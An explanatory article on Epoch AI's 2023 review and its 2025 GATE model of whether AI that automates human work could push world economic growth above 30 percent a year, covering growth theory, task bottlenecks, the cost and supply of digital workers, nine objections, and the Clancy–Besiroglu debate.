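# Epoch AI on explosive economic growth from AI automation: the 2023 review and the GATE model

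## What is explosive growth, and what did Epoch AI set out to find?

In the economics of artificial intelligence, explosive growth means that the world economy grows by more than 30 percent in a year, about ten times the rate of recent decades. Economists and AI researchers disagree over whether AI that can do most human work would cause it. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, has examined the question twice, in a 2023 review of the arguments and in GATE, a computer model of the economy that it released in 2025.

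Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, call a year's growth explosive if real gross world product (GWP) exceeds 130 percent of its highest earlier annual value. Real GWP is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year. Using the earlier peak excludes recoveries from a war or a slump. A single year is enough, so the surge doesn't have to last.

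Output growing at 30 percent a year doubles in about 2.6 years, compared with about 23 years at 3 percent. A decade of 30 percent growth multiplies output almost fourteenfold, which would take nearly ninety years at 3 percent. No large economy has come close to 30 percent growth. China, while catching up with richer countries, sustained about 10 percent a year and reached about 15 percent at its fastest. But the world's growth rate has risen tenfold before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that it took thousands of years to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 percent a year, then only a few hundred to rise from 0.3 to 3 percent.

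### Why labour matters so much

Growth theory describes an economy with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. A common version is

Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3

where Y is output, L is the number of workers and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings and the like. A is total factor productivity (TFP), output per unit of combined inputs, which economists use as their measure of the level of technology. In this formula, doubling the workers alone raises output by about 62 percent, and doubling the capital alone raises it by about 23 percent. Doubling both doubles output. Economists call that constant returns to scale, and the intuition is simple: copy every factory, along with the workers inside it, and the copies turn out as much as the originals.

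Ideas behave differently because technology is non-rival, as the economist Paul Romer pointed out in 1990. A factory that adopts a new solar panel design does not stop the factory next door from using it, so the copied factories need no second stock of ideas. If technology improves as well, output more than doubles (doubling A, L and K together in the formula raises Y fourfold). These increasing returns to scale make runaway growth possible in theory.

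Whether explosive growth happens depends on which inputs are accumulable, meaning that a society can increase them by reinvesting its output. Capital is accumulable, but adding capital alone has diminishing returns. If the number of workers stays the same, each doubling of machines adds the same 23 percent to output but costs twice as much as the previous doubling. Technology is also accumulable, but improving it requires researchers.

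Labour is probably the only key input that people cannot readily scale up as the economy grows, according to Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, the institute's summary of the review. For most of history, labour did grow with the economy, because more output meant more food, and more food meant more people. More people also had more ideas, which raised output again. Davidson dates the end of that loop to around 1880, when families in the richer countries began to have fewer children as their incomes rose. Since about 1900, income per head in the leading economies has grown at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year.

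Davidson assigns a probability of about 75 percent to semi-endogenous growth models as the explanation for that steadiness. In these models, research raises productivity but new ideas get harder to find, so lasting growth needs ever more research. The number of researchers has grown exponentially, and this has kept growth at a constant rate.

If AI can do a person's job, a firm can buy more labour with its profits just as it buys more machines, and the old loop can run again with AI systems in place of people. A digital worker here means the amount of running AI that does one person's work on a task. Erdil and Besiroglu give three arguments that this change could cause explosive growth: increasing returns to scale could come back, the stock of digital workers could expand quickly, and output could make a one-off jump if automation comes quickly.

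### Bottlenecks

Labour is not one thing, however. People do a great many different tasks, and AI may take over some of them long before others. To study that case economists replace the single quantity L with a formula that combines tasks:

Y = (∫ x_i^ρ di)^(1/ρ), with ρ below zero

x_i is the amount of input to task i, and the integral adds up all the tasks, which are indexed from 0 to 1. The substitution parameter, ρ, sets how well abundant input to one task can make up for scarce input to another. When ρ is negative, raising a large input to the power ρ gives a small number, so abundant tasks add almost nothing to the sum and scarce tasks dominate it. The outer exponent, 1/ρ, converts the sum back into a quantity of output.

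Suppose a clinic has two equally important tasks, reading scans and examining patients, and ρ is −1. The clinic starts with one unit of each, and its output is one. Software that reads ten times as many scans raises output by 82 percent, and software that reads a hundred times as many raises it by 98 percent. More scans can't more than double output while the doctors examine the same number of patients. If the people who used to read scans move to examining patients and double the effort there, output can approach four times its original level.

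This is called the bottleneck effect, or the Baumol effect, after the economist William Baumol, who observed that playing a string quartet takes as many players and minutes as it ever did, while other goods get cheaper to produce. Most of the income also goes to the scarce task. If prices reflect what each task adds to output, examinations account for 99 percent of the value of the clinic's work once it reads a hundred scans for every one it used to read.

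Published estimates usually give the elasticity of substitution, σ, instead of ρ. It measures by what percentage buyers shift the proportions of two inputs when the relative price of the two changes by 1 percent. The conversion is σ = 1/(1−ρ). For the clinic, with unlimited scan reading, different values give these ceilings on output:

| ρ | σ | Ceiling if staff stay put | Ceiling if staff move |
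|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 4 times | 8 times |
| −1 | 0.50 | 2 times | 4 times |
| −2 | 0.33 | 1.4 times | 2.8 times |
| −5 | 0.17 | 1.1 times | 2.3 times |

As ρ approaches zero the ceiling disappears. As ρ falls toward minus infinity, output simply equals the amount of the scarcest task.

Any forecast therefore depends heavily on the choice of ρ, and the evidence for it is indirect. Erdil and Besiroglu rely on an analysis of many US studies by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke (2020), who put σ between 0.45 and 0.87, or ρ between about −1.2 and −0.15. Those studies concern capital and labour as a whole. Applying the same range to the tasks that AI performs and the tasks it leaves to people is an assumption.

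### The question before Epoch

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, put intelligent machines into a standard growth model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In the model, computers first take the few jobs where their advantage is greatest, and human wages rise. Once computers are cheap enough to do most jobs, machine workers multiply, wages can fall as fast as the price of computers, and growth speeds up by a factor of ten or more.

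Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones made the bottleneck effect central to *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2018). They treated AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. In their model, automation can continue for generations without growth accelerating, because the automated parts of the economy shrink as a share of spending, as farming did, and the tasks that are hard to improve increasingly limit growth. They also found conditions under which growth accelerates without limit, notably when machines take over all research.

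Davidson wrote the 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI. His colleague Ajeya Cotra had estimated about an 80 percent chance that by 2100 AI would be able to push world growth to 20 or 30 percent a year. Davidson wanted to know whether economics gave strong reasons to dismiss that estimate.

Output per person has grown steadily for a century and a half, which suggests that it will continue to grow at a similar rate. Over the past ten thousand years, however, growth has accelerated, and a curve that Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted to that longer record reaches infinite output by 2047. Davidson did not trust the extrapolation because it assumes that higher output still leads to population growth. Growth since 1960 has indeed been slower than the curve implies.

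The evidence that population drove the earlier acceleration is suggestive but thin. The economist Michael Kremer compared five long-isolated regions and found that their technology levels in 1500 ranked in exactly the same order as their populations in 10,000 BCE. The loop from people to ideas would produce this pattern, but the comparison has only five data points. The industrial revolution also came on faster than Roodman's model can easily explain, which fits a single leap better than a smooth acceleration. Most papers on very long-run growth favour the single-leap explanation.

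Davidson also looked at a survey in which every expert thought it 90 percent likely that growth per head would average below 5 percent a year until 2100. The survey didn't mention AI or ask about extreme outcomes, so it is weaker evidence than it seems. The report concluded that explosive growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain.

### What the review added, and who wrote it

By 2023 the main arguments had been made, but it was much less clear how strong an objection would have to be to defeat the case for explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu took nine objections and, where they could, calculated what it would take to block explosive growth, such as how large a share of tasks AI would have to leave to people or how slowly investment would have to respond. They then used their judgement to rate each objection on a fixed scale of probabilities, on which "unlikely" means 10 to 33 percent.

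Epoch AI asks what would happen to growth if AI became able to do most or all of the economic tasks that people do. It does not argue that we should expect such AI, and leaves that case to other work.

When they wrote the review, Erdil was at Epoch and Besiroglu was at both Epoch and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They posted the review in September 2023 and revised it in July 2024. Open Philanthropy, which had published Davidson's report, funded the review.

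The review works through several small models separately. In March 2025, *GATE* (Erdil et al., 2025) combined the pieces into one simulation, in which spending on computing power automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the output pays for more computing power. Erdil started the project and built the early prototype, Andrei Potlogea refined the economics, and Besiroglu coordinated the work. Anson Ho, Jaime Sevilla and Matthew Barnett were the other core contributors, while Edu Roldan, Matej Vrzla and Robert Sandler designed and built the interactive version. In the documentation, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts that depend on the user's assumptions, rather than its own predictions.

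Potlogea and Ho followed in June 2025 with *AI and explosive growth redux*, an essay on what they had learned from running the model. Potlogea teaches economics at the University of Edinburgh, and Ho is a researcher at Epoch. They place their results in the context of wide disagreement among experts. The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to raise US output by less than 2 percent in total over ten years, while others think growth of 30 percent in a single year is plausible. Potlogea and Ho write that if they could take only one lesson from the literature, it would be that AI labour is far easier to accumulate than human labour.

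On 17 April 2025, between those two publications, *Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) announced a company that builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can learn to do people's jobs. Its stated aim is "the full automation of the economy", and the founders wrote that explosive growth was the likely result and that they wanted it as soon as possible. Barnett had already left Epoch, and Fortune reported that the other two would leave about a month later. Some people online accused Epoch of having helped advance powerful AI all along. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was pursuing the company's technology and staff in August 2026.

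The review's two authors thus acquired a financial stake in the outcome they had studied, though they announced the company nineteen months after posting the paper. The stake is little reason to doubt the thresholds, which anyone can recompute, but a better reason for caution about the ratings, which depend on their judgment of what is likely.

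## Why would AI that replaces labour push growth above 30 percent?

### Increasing returns to scale

For an economy in which AI can do every job, Erdil and Besiroglu put digital workers and machines into a single stock, K, and write

Y = A × K^β

where A is again the level of technology. β is the percentage by which output rises when the stock rises by 1 percent. For machines alone it is about 0.3. With digital workers included it should be close to 1 (constant returns to scale), or somewhat lower if production also depends on things that nobody can make more of, such as land.

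Technology improves through research, but with diminishing returns:

growth rate of A ∝ A^(−φ) × R^λ

R is research spending. A larger φ means ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a λ below 1 means extra spending yields less than proportionate gains. The ratio r = λ/φ is the return to research. If research spending grows by 1 percent a year, technology can keep growing by r percent a year. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) estimated r at about 0.32 for the US economy, so productivity grows by 1 percent for roughly every 3 percent growth in research effort.

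Suppose output is growing by 10 percent a year and society invests a fixed share of it. The stock of machines and digital workers then grows by 10 percent too, and the extra research improves technology by 3.2 percent. If β is 1, output now grows by 13.2 percent. Investment speeds up to match, which supports output growth of 17.4 percent, and so on. Each round multiplies the growth rate by r + β, so growth accelerates without limit if

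r + β > 1

If r is 0.32, any β above 0.68 is enough. The value for machines alone is 0.3, well below that threshold. In these models, this is why growth has depended on a growing population.

Erdil and Besiroglu argue that semi-endogenous models fit history fairly well, including the end of the long acceleration once population growth slowed. In these models, the maximum rate of economic growth depends on the maximum rate of population growth. The review puts the resulting limit at around 3 percent a year, in line with the historical record. That match is looser than it looks, because the review puts output growth at about 1.5 times population growth, while the equations in its appendix give about 2.4 times.

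Other economists, such as Douglass North and Daron Acemoglu, explain growth mainly by institutions like secure property rights. If they are right, adding workers may not speed growth up much. Erdil and Besiroglu agree that this is a reason to be less confident, but they find the feedback persuasive even if something else drove past growth. This is reasonable because the feedback requires only that investment and research yield roughly what they do now. But history is also the only evidence that the feedback can operate across a whole economy.

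Even if growth accelerates, when it passes 30 percent depends greatly on how fast the economy is growing when the feedback begins. In the review's model, the growth rate rises at least in proportion to output raised to the power (r + β − 1)/(β + 1/φ). With β and λ both at 1, that power is only 0.24, so output has to grow about 13,000-fold before the growth rate rises tenfold. On this minimum path, an economy that starts at 3 percent a year reaches 30 percent after about 125 years, while one that starts at 20 percent takes only seven. If β is 0.7, just above the threshold, the economy that starts at 3 percent takes about 1,500 years. The growth rate when the feedback begins depends on how cheaply society can add digital workers.

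### Growth from digital workers alone

To isolate this effect, Erdil and Besiroglu freeze technology and return to the standard formula, Y = A × L^0.7 × K^0.3. L now includes digital workers as well as people, and K is other capital. Society saves a share s of its output and can buy a digital worker for c dollars, a one-off price for the hardware and the electricity to run it. Long-run growth is highest when 70 percent of investment goes into digital workers and 30 percent into other capital, and the growth rate is then

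g ≈ 1262 × s × c^(−0.7)

The constant comes from US data for 2019: output of $20 trillion, 180 million workers and $70 trillion of capital.

If a digital worker costs $15,000, each one will in the long run have about $6,400 of other capital to work with and produce about $32,000 a year. Each dollar of this combined capital therefore yields about $1.50 of output a year. If society reinvests 20 percent of that output, the capital stock grows by 30 percent a year, and output grows with it.

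The $15,000 cost of a digital worker comes from a comparison with the brain. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) made a best guess that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, or about 3 × 10^22 a year (a FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer). Erdil and Besiroglu assumed that a dollar buys hardware capable of 2 × 10^18 FLOP a year. They based this on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip, at $30,000 plus $30,000 for energy over three years. But those inputs give about 8 × 10^17 FLOP a year per dollar, which raises the cost of a digital worker to $36,000. *GATE* uses 10^18 FLOP a year per dollar, which implies about $30,000.

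Hardware prices for 2026 don't lower the cost of matching the brain's computing power. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and cost $35 billion, which is $50,000 for each H100-equivalent. An H100 does up to about 2 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision common in AI. (The review's figure is twice as high because it includes a speed-up for calculations in which half the numbers are zero.) Half a chip running at full speed could then match the brain, at a cost of $25,000. At the 40 percent utilisation that the review assumes, it would take 1.25 chips, costing $62,500. The new price is higher partly because it covers servers and buildings, which the review left out.

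| Assumption | Cost of a digital worker | Savings rate needed for 30% growth | With depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review's hardware price | $15,000 | 20% | 35% |
| GATE's hardware price | $30,000 | 32% | 57% |
| Review's inputs, recalculated | $36,000 | 37% | 65% |
| 2026 data centre, full speed | $25,000 | 28% | 50% |
| 2026 data centre, 40% utilisation | $62,500 | 54% | 96% |
| Review's price, high brain estimate | $150,000 | 100% | impossible |

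The world saves about 27 percent of its output, which is enough for 30 percent growth at the review's price but not at GATE's. That growth is impossible under Carlsmith's higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 FLOP per second, because society would have to save all of its output at the review's price and 160 percent of it at GATE's.

The last column accounts for depreciation. Erdil and Besiroglu treat depreciation as negligible in their main calculation, and note that even a rate of 30 percent a year would only double the required savings rate to 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. GATE's documentation sets depreciation at 30 percent a year for computing hardware, because the graphics chips in one large supercomputer lasted 2.8 years on average, and at 6.5 percent for other capital. With those rates, the savings rate reached in East Asia would be high enough only for the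 cheapest case in the table.

The paper has better replies on the cost itself. It cites an estimate that the price of a given amount of computing halves about every 2.5 years, which would make hardware 16 times cheaper after a decade and about 250 times cheaper after two. Developers can train a system once and copy it as often as they like, and they can choose the best system to copy. Software may also use computing power more efficiently than the brain does. Hardware can run around the clock, while a full-time employee works about 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year. That alone could cut the cost of a digital worker to about a quarter, which would bring even the $62,500 figure back to roughly $15,000.

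Physical work pushes the cost up again. Erdil and Besiroglu leave out robots, but note that an industrial robot for a job such as spot welding costs on the order of $100,000. If one digital worker in four needed such a robot, the average cost would rise from $15,000 to $40,000 and the required savings rate from 20 to 40 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu expect robots to get cheaper as production expands but do not estimate by how much.

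The formula also assumes that labour can easily stand in for other capital. An American worker today has about $390,000 of buildings and machines to work with, compared with $6,400 for a digital worker in the long-run calculation. The review's production function has an elasticity of substitution between labour and capital of exactly 1, above the range of 0.45 to 0.87 that the authors cite elsewhere. Using that range in the same calculation, with today's income shares as the starting point, raises the required savings rate from 20 percent to between 25 and 58 percent. The calculation also uses American productivity. If digital workers were only as productive as the average worker worldwide, the required rate would be about 54 percent.

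Another objection concerns what the extra output would consist of. If population and output both doubled, consumption per person would stay the same. Digital workers presumably won't consume goods themselves, so the extra output would have to take the form of higher consumption per person, which may be harder to expand without new kinds of goods. Erdil and Besiroglu see some truth in this, but reply that lifting everyone to the living standard of a country's richest residents would raise output by orders of magnitude in most countries and require no new technology. Their reply is more convincing for houses and medical care than for goods whose appeal depends on other people not having them.

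### Delays and the supply of chips

So far the calculation has money turning into working hardware at once. Erdil and Besiroglu add a delay by letting actual investment catch up with intended investment at a rate η, so that 1/η is roughly the delay in years. If growth without the delay would be g₀, growth with it is

g = (η/2) × (√(1 + 4g₀/η) − 1)

When η equals g₀, growth falls to about 62 percent of its original value. If growth would be 30 percent without a delay, this means a 3.3-year delay reduces it to 18.5 percent. A two-year delay would reduce it to 21 percent, and getting back to 30 would require society to raise its saving rate by 60 percent, from 20 to 32 percent of output. Two years is realistic for chips, since GATE's documentation cites a study in which new chip factories took 1.6 to 2.2 years from the start of construction to production.

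The authors say that this effect "can be safely ignored" because the other numbers are much less certain. That is fair if digital workers are very cheap. But at the prices in the table, growth is close enough to the threshold that a two-year delay can determine whether growth crosses it.

Growth in the early years could be faster than the long-run formula implies, however, because the first digital workers would share the buildings and machines that already exist. If those stay fixed, adding about 82 million digital workers would expand the US workforce by 45 percent and raise output by 30 percent. One year of such growth is enough to meet the definition of explosive growth. At $62,500 each, the digital workers would cost $5.1 trillion, about a quarter of US output in 2019.

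In that case chips would run short before savings did. The 82 million workers would need about 100 million H100-equivalents. Voronoi's *Ranked* reports that Nvidia sold 2.96 million in the last quarter of 2025, 65.5 percent of the total for the large chip designers. Together these designers were selling about 18 million a year. You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, sales would reach 100 million H100-equivalents a year in late 2027.

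Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in their 2023 review that all the world's computing hardware could run at most 100 million simulated workers. At the end of 2025, AI chips equivalent to about 16 million H100s were in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. By the brain comparison, they could run 13 million simulated workers at 40 percent utilisation and 32 million at full speed. These figures aren't directly comparable with the review's estimate, which covered every kind of computer. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, AI chips alone should be able to run 100 million simulated workers by some point between the end of 2026 and the end of 2027.

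Estimates that start from actual AI models instead of the brain vary even more. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated about 7 million for companies like OpenAI, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to 300 million. This covered only tasks that AI could already do. A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the chips made over the following two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models, or billions on cheaper ones. Growth in computing power may understate growth in the capacity to run agents, which Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found to be nearly twice as large. Still, an agent counts as a digital worker only if it does as much of a task as a person would.

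Erdil and Besiroglu also assume that the price of hardware stays constant however much the economy buys, which they acknowledge is a simplification. By 2026 this assumption looked doubtful. Sevilla (2026) found in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, was growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Li and Bye identify high-bandwidth memory as the component that limits chip production. A rush to buy digital workers would push up their price, at least until new factories opened.

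### A one-time jump in output

Growth can also exceed 30 percent for a while without staying permanently higher. Economists call a lasting change in the growth rate a growth effect and a one-off rise in output a level effect. Automation could have a very large level effect even if people still had to do some of the work.

To estimate its size, Erdil and Besiroglu use the task-combination formula with a negative substitution parameter, ρ. At first the economy spreads its total input, I, evenly over all tasks, and output is A × I. Then AI takes over all but a share u of the tasks, and supplies so much work on them that they no longer limit output. Their terms drop out of the formula. The economy can now move its original input to the tasks that remain, each of which gets I/u. Output becomes

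Y = A × (u × (I/u)^ρ)^(1/ρ) = A × I × u^((1−ρ)/ρ)

so it has risen by a factor of u^((1−ρ)/ρ). With 10 percent of tasks unautomated and ρ at −1, that is 0.1^(−2), or 100-fold.

A rise of that size counts as explosive growth only if it happens quickly enough. Output that grows by 30 percent a year rises 100-fold in about 17.5 years. If the same rise were spread evenly over 30 years, growth would be about 17 percent a year, which is below the threshold. The table gives the size of the rise for other values and, in brackets, the longest period over which it would produce 30 percent growth every year.

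| Unautomated share | ρ = −0.5 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 8,000 times (34 years) | 400 times (23 years) | 89 times (17 years) |
| 10% | 1,000 times (26 years) | 100 times (17.5 years) | 32 times (13 years) |
| 25% | 64 times (16 years) | 16 times (11 years) | 8 times (8 years) |

The authors think only a ρ below about −2 would prevent a massive increase, and that such low values are probably outside the plausible range. But the results also rely on workers changing jobs. If they didn't, the increase would be tenfold instead of 100-fold, and it would have to happen within nine years.

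The authors also concede that nobody has good evidence about u. Even if AI could do everything, people would still do some tasks because running the AI would cost more than hiring someone, and the argument doesn't show that such tasks would make up less than, say, 25 percent of the total. The authors also cannot rule out that automation will take decades.

The assumption of practically unlimited AI work is the hardest to accept. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI adds only nine times the existing input on each task, output can rise at most tenfold, even with full automation. In the 100-fold example, raising the input on automated tasks to 100 times its old level increases output only 53-fold. That would take about 90 digital workers for every person now employed, or more than 300 billion worldwide. By the brain comparison, this is at least ten thousand times as many as the AI chips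 in operation at the end of 2025 could run. A jump on this scale is therefore possible only if digital workers become very cheap and plentiful. Erdil and Besiroglu call the argument for such a jump a "worst-case scenario" argument, because it allows for explosive growth while people still hold essential jobs, but they advise against relying on it where their other two arguments fail.

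## What could prevent explosive growth, and how likely did the authors think it was?

Erdil and Besiroglu searched harder for reasons explosive growth might not happen than for reasons to expect it. They rated each of their nine objections as "unlikely" (10 to 33 percent) or "very unlikely" (1 to 10 percent) to prevent it.

| Objection | How it would hold growth down | Authors' main reply | Rating |
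|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Governments restrict the training or use of AI | Restrictions would have to be global and last for decades | Unlikely |
| Inputs that cannot be accumulated | Land, energy or something else runs short | There is room for about 100-fold growth | Unlikely |
| Slow automation | The gains arrive over many decades | The last tasks automated add the most | Unlikely |
| Alignment failures | AI is too unreliable to work without people | A large share of tasks would have to stay with people | Unlikely |
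| Mismeasured output | Official statistics miss the growth | Statistical agencies show little systematic bias | Unlikely |
| Harder research | Technology stalls | Adding digital workers could be enough without new technology | Very unlikely |
| Preference for human-made goods | People pay for human work even when AI does it better | This covers too few tasks | Very unlikely |
| Record of past technologies | Electricity and computers did not speed up growth | Neither made labour accumulable | Very unlikely |
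| Physical limits | The laws of physics cap production | The economy is far from the limits | Very unlikely |

No objection has a rating above 33 percent, so the authors' doubts come more from the number of objections than from any single one.

### Regulation and alignment

Training the most capable AI is easier to regulate because it takes vast amounts of data and computing power. Governments could limit large training runs, require humans to supervise AI in courts and hospitals, or use intellectual property law to keep data out of training.

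Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such rules would hold across the world for decades. Governments would have strong reasons to allow AI that could multiply output and bring military advantage. Better software also halves the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance every 9 to 16 months, according to estimates they cite, and the human brain shows that human-level ability needs no more energy or data than one person uses. A lasting ban might therefore eventually require unprecedented surveillance. They expect AI regulation to be less like the regulation of nuclear power and more like nuclear arms control, which has not stopped nuclear weapons from spreading.

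Their main historical example is Britain, which banned skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machinery during the Industrial Revolution. From the 1780s to the 1840s, smugglers got workers, machines and blueprints out anyway, and Britain eventually repealed the bans as futile. This is good evidence that a valuable technology will spread to other countries, but weaker evidence about whether governments can restrain a technology at home, because Britain was not trying to limit its own use of the machines.

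Even a ban that covered most of the world might only delay explosive growth. Suppose countries with a quarter of world output allow AI and grow by 40 percent a year, while the rest ban it and grow by 3 percent. World growth starts at about 12 percent and reaches 30 percent after about seven years, when the countries that allow AI produce almost three-quarters of world output.

In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence that would apply to the kind of AI the review assumes. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence to include AI that matches human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules, and make it US policy to seek similar bans abroad. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, which the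 sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposed a ban for the kind of reason the review anticipated. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because, he argued, authoritarian states must not build it first. He did want to slow down, and Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (getting AI systems to act as people intend).

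In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Amodei also proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a much stronger model to improve the next one. Lifland estimated that the waiting period would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both delays are far too short to prevent explosive growth.

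Poor alignment could hold growth back even without regulation. Companies might not want to deploy AI they couldn't trust, or might keep people in charge of important decisions. Either would raise the unautomated share of tasks, u. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could plausibly block explosive growth if u were 25 percent and the substitution parameter, ρ, were about −2, which would limit the one-time rise in output to eightfold. They consider both values pessimistic, but concede that alignment problems make 25 percent more plausible. If early failures made AI unprofitable, companies would slow down out of self-interest, even without a global agreement.

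### Land, energy and physical limits

To estimate how often a scarce input gets in the way of growth, the authors turn to history. Since the agricultural era the world's growth rate has risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude, or roughly 30-fold, and one new constraint, slow population growth, has appeared in that time. If constraints keep appearing at that rate, the chance of meeting another before growth rises tenfold is

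1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5) = 40 percent

A single event is weak evidence for a rate. If the earlier acceleration is measured as a rise in growth from 0.03 to 3 percent a year, or two orders of magnitude, the chance falls to 33 percent.

The authors then estimate how much room is left for growth. Towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, and by their figures sunlight delivers about a thousand times as much energy as people use. They conclude that output could grow at least 100-fold without any improvement in efficiency, which would allow explosive growth if the transition to full automation took 20 years or less. But 100-fold growth over 20 years averages 26 percent a year, which is below the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth. The land figures also leave room for only 67-fold growth, even if people built on every farm and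 forest.

The four-point shortfall matters little, because a single year above 30 percent counts as explosive and growth is unlikely to be even. It matters more how quickly people could bring new land and energy into use. The authors argue that, with AI's help, the world could grow twice as fast as China did in its best year. They put the risk well below 40 percent, partly because digital workers could produce explosive growth for a while before any shortage limited it.

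The laws of physics must also stop growth eventually. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that these laws would allow 10^40 FLOP of computing a year on Earth, enough to simulate 10^17 workers, or about ten million times the world's population. Energy would run short sooner. If each simulated worker needed as much energy as a person uses today, there would be enough for 1,000 to 10,000 times the current population.

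The authors give inconsistent figures for how much of the available energy people already use. Their figures for land and energy imply about 0.1 percent of the sunlight reaching Earth, but they put it at 0.01 percent when discussing physical limits. Sunlight carries about 1,360 watts per square metre above the atmosphere, or 1.7 × 10^17 watts over the disc that Earth presents to the Sun. That is four times the authors' total for sunlight, and it puts human use at about 0.02 percent. The discrepancy hardly affects the argument, because at 30 percent annual growth a tenfold difference in the room for growth amounts to only about nine years, and even 10,000-fold growth would take only 35.

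### Slow automation

If AI takes over tasks slowly enough, output can rise enormously without ever growing by 30 percent in a year. A 10,000-fold rise spread evenly over 80 years is only 12 percent a year. Physical work could plausibly cause such a delay, because automating it with robots may take far more data, computing power and research than automating office work.

Erdil and Besiroglu think an 80-year delay is implausible. In the studies they cite, full automation takes at most about ten billion times as much training computation as the first noticeable effects on the economy. They expect better hardware, better software and more spending to close even that gap in 30 to 40 years. A 10,000-fold rise in output would average 36 percent a year over 30 years, or 26 percent over 40. If growth is even, their slowest case therefore falls below the threshold for explosive growth.

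Growth would probably be uneven, however, because the last tasks to be automated add the most to output. Suppose AI takes over 1 percent of today's tasks each year and does unlimited work on them, while people move to the remaining tasks. If ρ is −1, output is proportional to 1/u² under the formula for the one-time jump.

| Share of tasks automated during the year | Growth that year |
|---|---|
| From 0 to 1 percent | 2% |
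| From 50 to 51 percent | 4% |
| From 90 to 91 percent | 23% |
| From 92 to 93 percent | 31% |
| From 95 to 96 percent | 56% |
| From 98 to 99 percent | 300% |

When only 10 percent of tasks are left to automate, all workers are doing those tasks. Automating a tenth of them gives each remaining task 11 percent more workers and removes a tenth of the remaining bottlenecks. Automating the same number of tasks early in the process barely changes the number of workers per task or the share of bottlenecks left.

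The surge comes only if automation is nearly complete. If automation stopped at 90 percent, growth in this example would peak at 21 percent. Limits on the supply of AI work would also weaken the surge. If AI took over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, instead of 1 percent of the original total, growth would stay at 2 percent indefinitely.

### Statistics, tastes and research

Official statistics could miss explosive growth if agencies were slow to count new products or left out free services such as Wikipedia. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that revisions to official figures in rich countries show little systematic error, and that counting free online content would have added only about 0.03 percentage points a year to US growth from 1995 to 2014. They also say they would not mind much if the statistics missed the surge, because output is only a proxy for what interests them. This is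 in tension with their definition of explosive growth, which relies on measured output.

Some work may keep its value only because a person does it. People still pay to watch human chess players, although computers play better. The authors guess, without giving data, that this applies to 5 to 10 percent of tasks. With ρ at −0.4, automating the rest could still raise output at least 3,000-fold.

If research turned out to be harder than past data suggest, the feedback from output to technology could be too weak to make growth accelerate. The authors rate this objection so low because it would not affect growth from adding digital workers.

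### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

In spring 2023 Besiroglu debated these questions with Matt Clancy, an economist at Open Philanthropy. The magazine Asterisk published their exchange, *The Great Inflection?*, that June. They discussed growth at ten times its usual rate, or about 20 percent a year, for at least a decade. Assuming AI could do most or all human tasks, Clancy put the chance at 10 to 20 percent and Besiroglu put it at 65 percent.

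Clancy's main evidence is that growth did not speed up over the past century, even as machines replaced dockworkers, assembly-line workers and people who did calculations by hand. The workers moved on to other tasks. This record fits the bottleneck model of Aghion, Jones and Jones, in which growth explodes only if automation becomes much faster or covers everything that innovation requires.

Besiroglu agreed, but expected automation to speed up. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production and required expensive changes around them, while a single AI system could take over many tasks at once. Companies can also buy more computing power much more easily than they can find more inventors. Besiroglu estimated that with 75 percent of tasks automated, ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human inputs. If ρ is −1, the bottleneck formula supports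 this estimate, since three times as many would be enough. But if ρ is −2, no number of them could double output unless people also moved to the remaining tasks.

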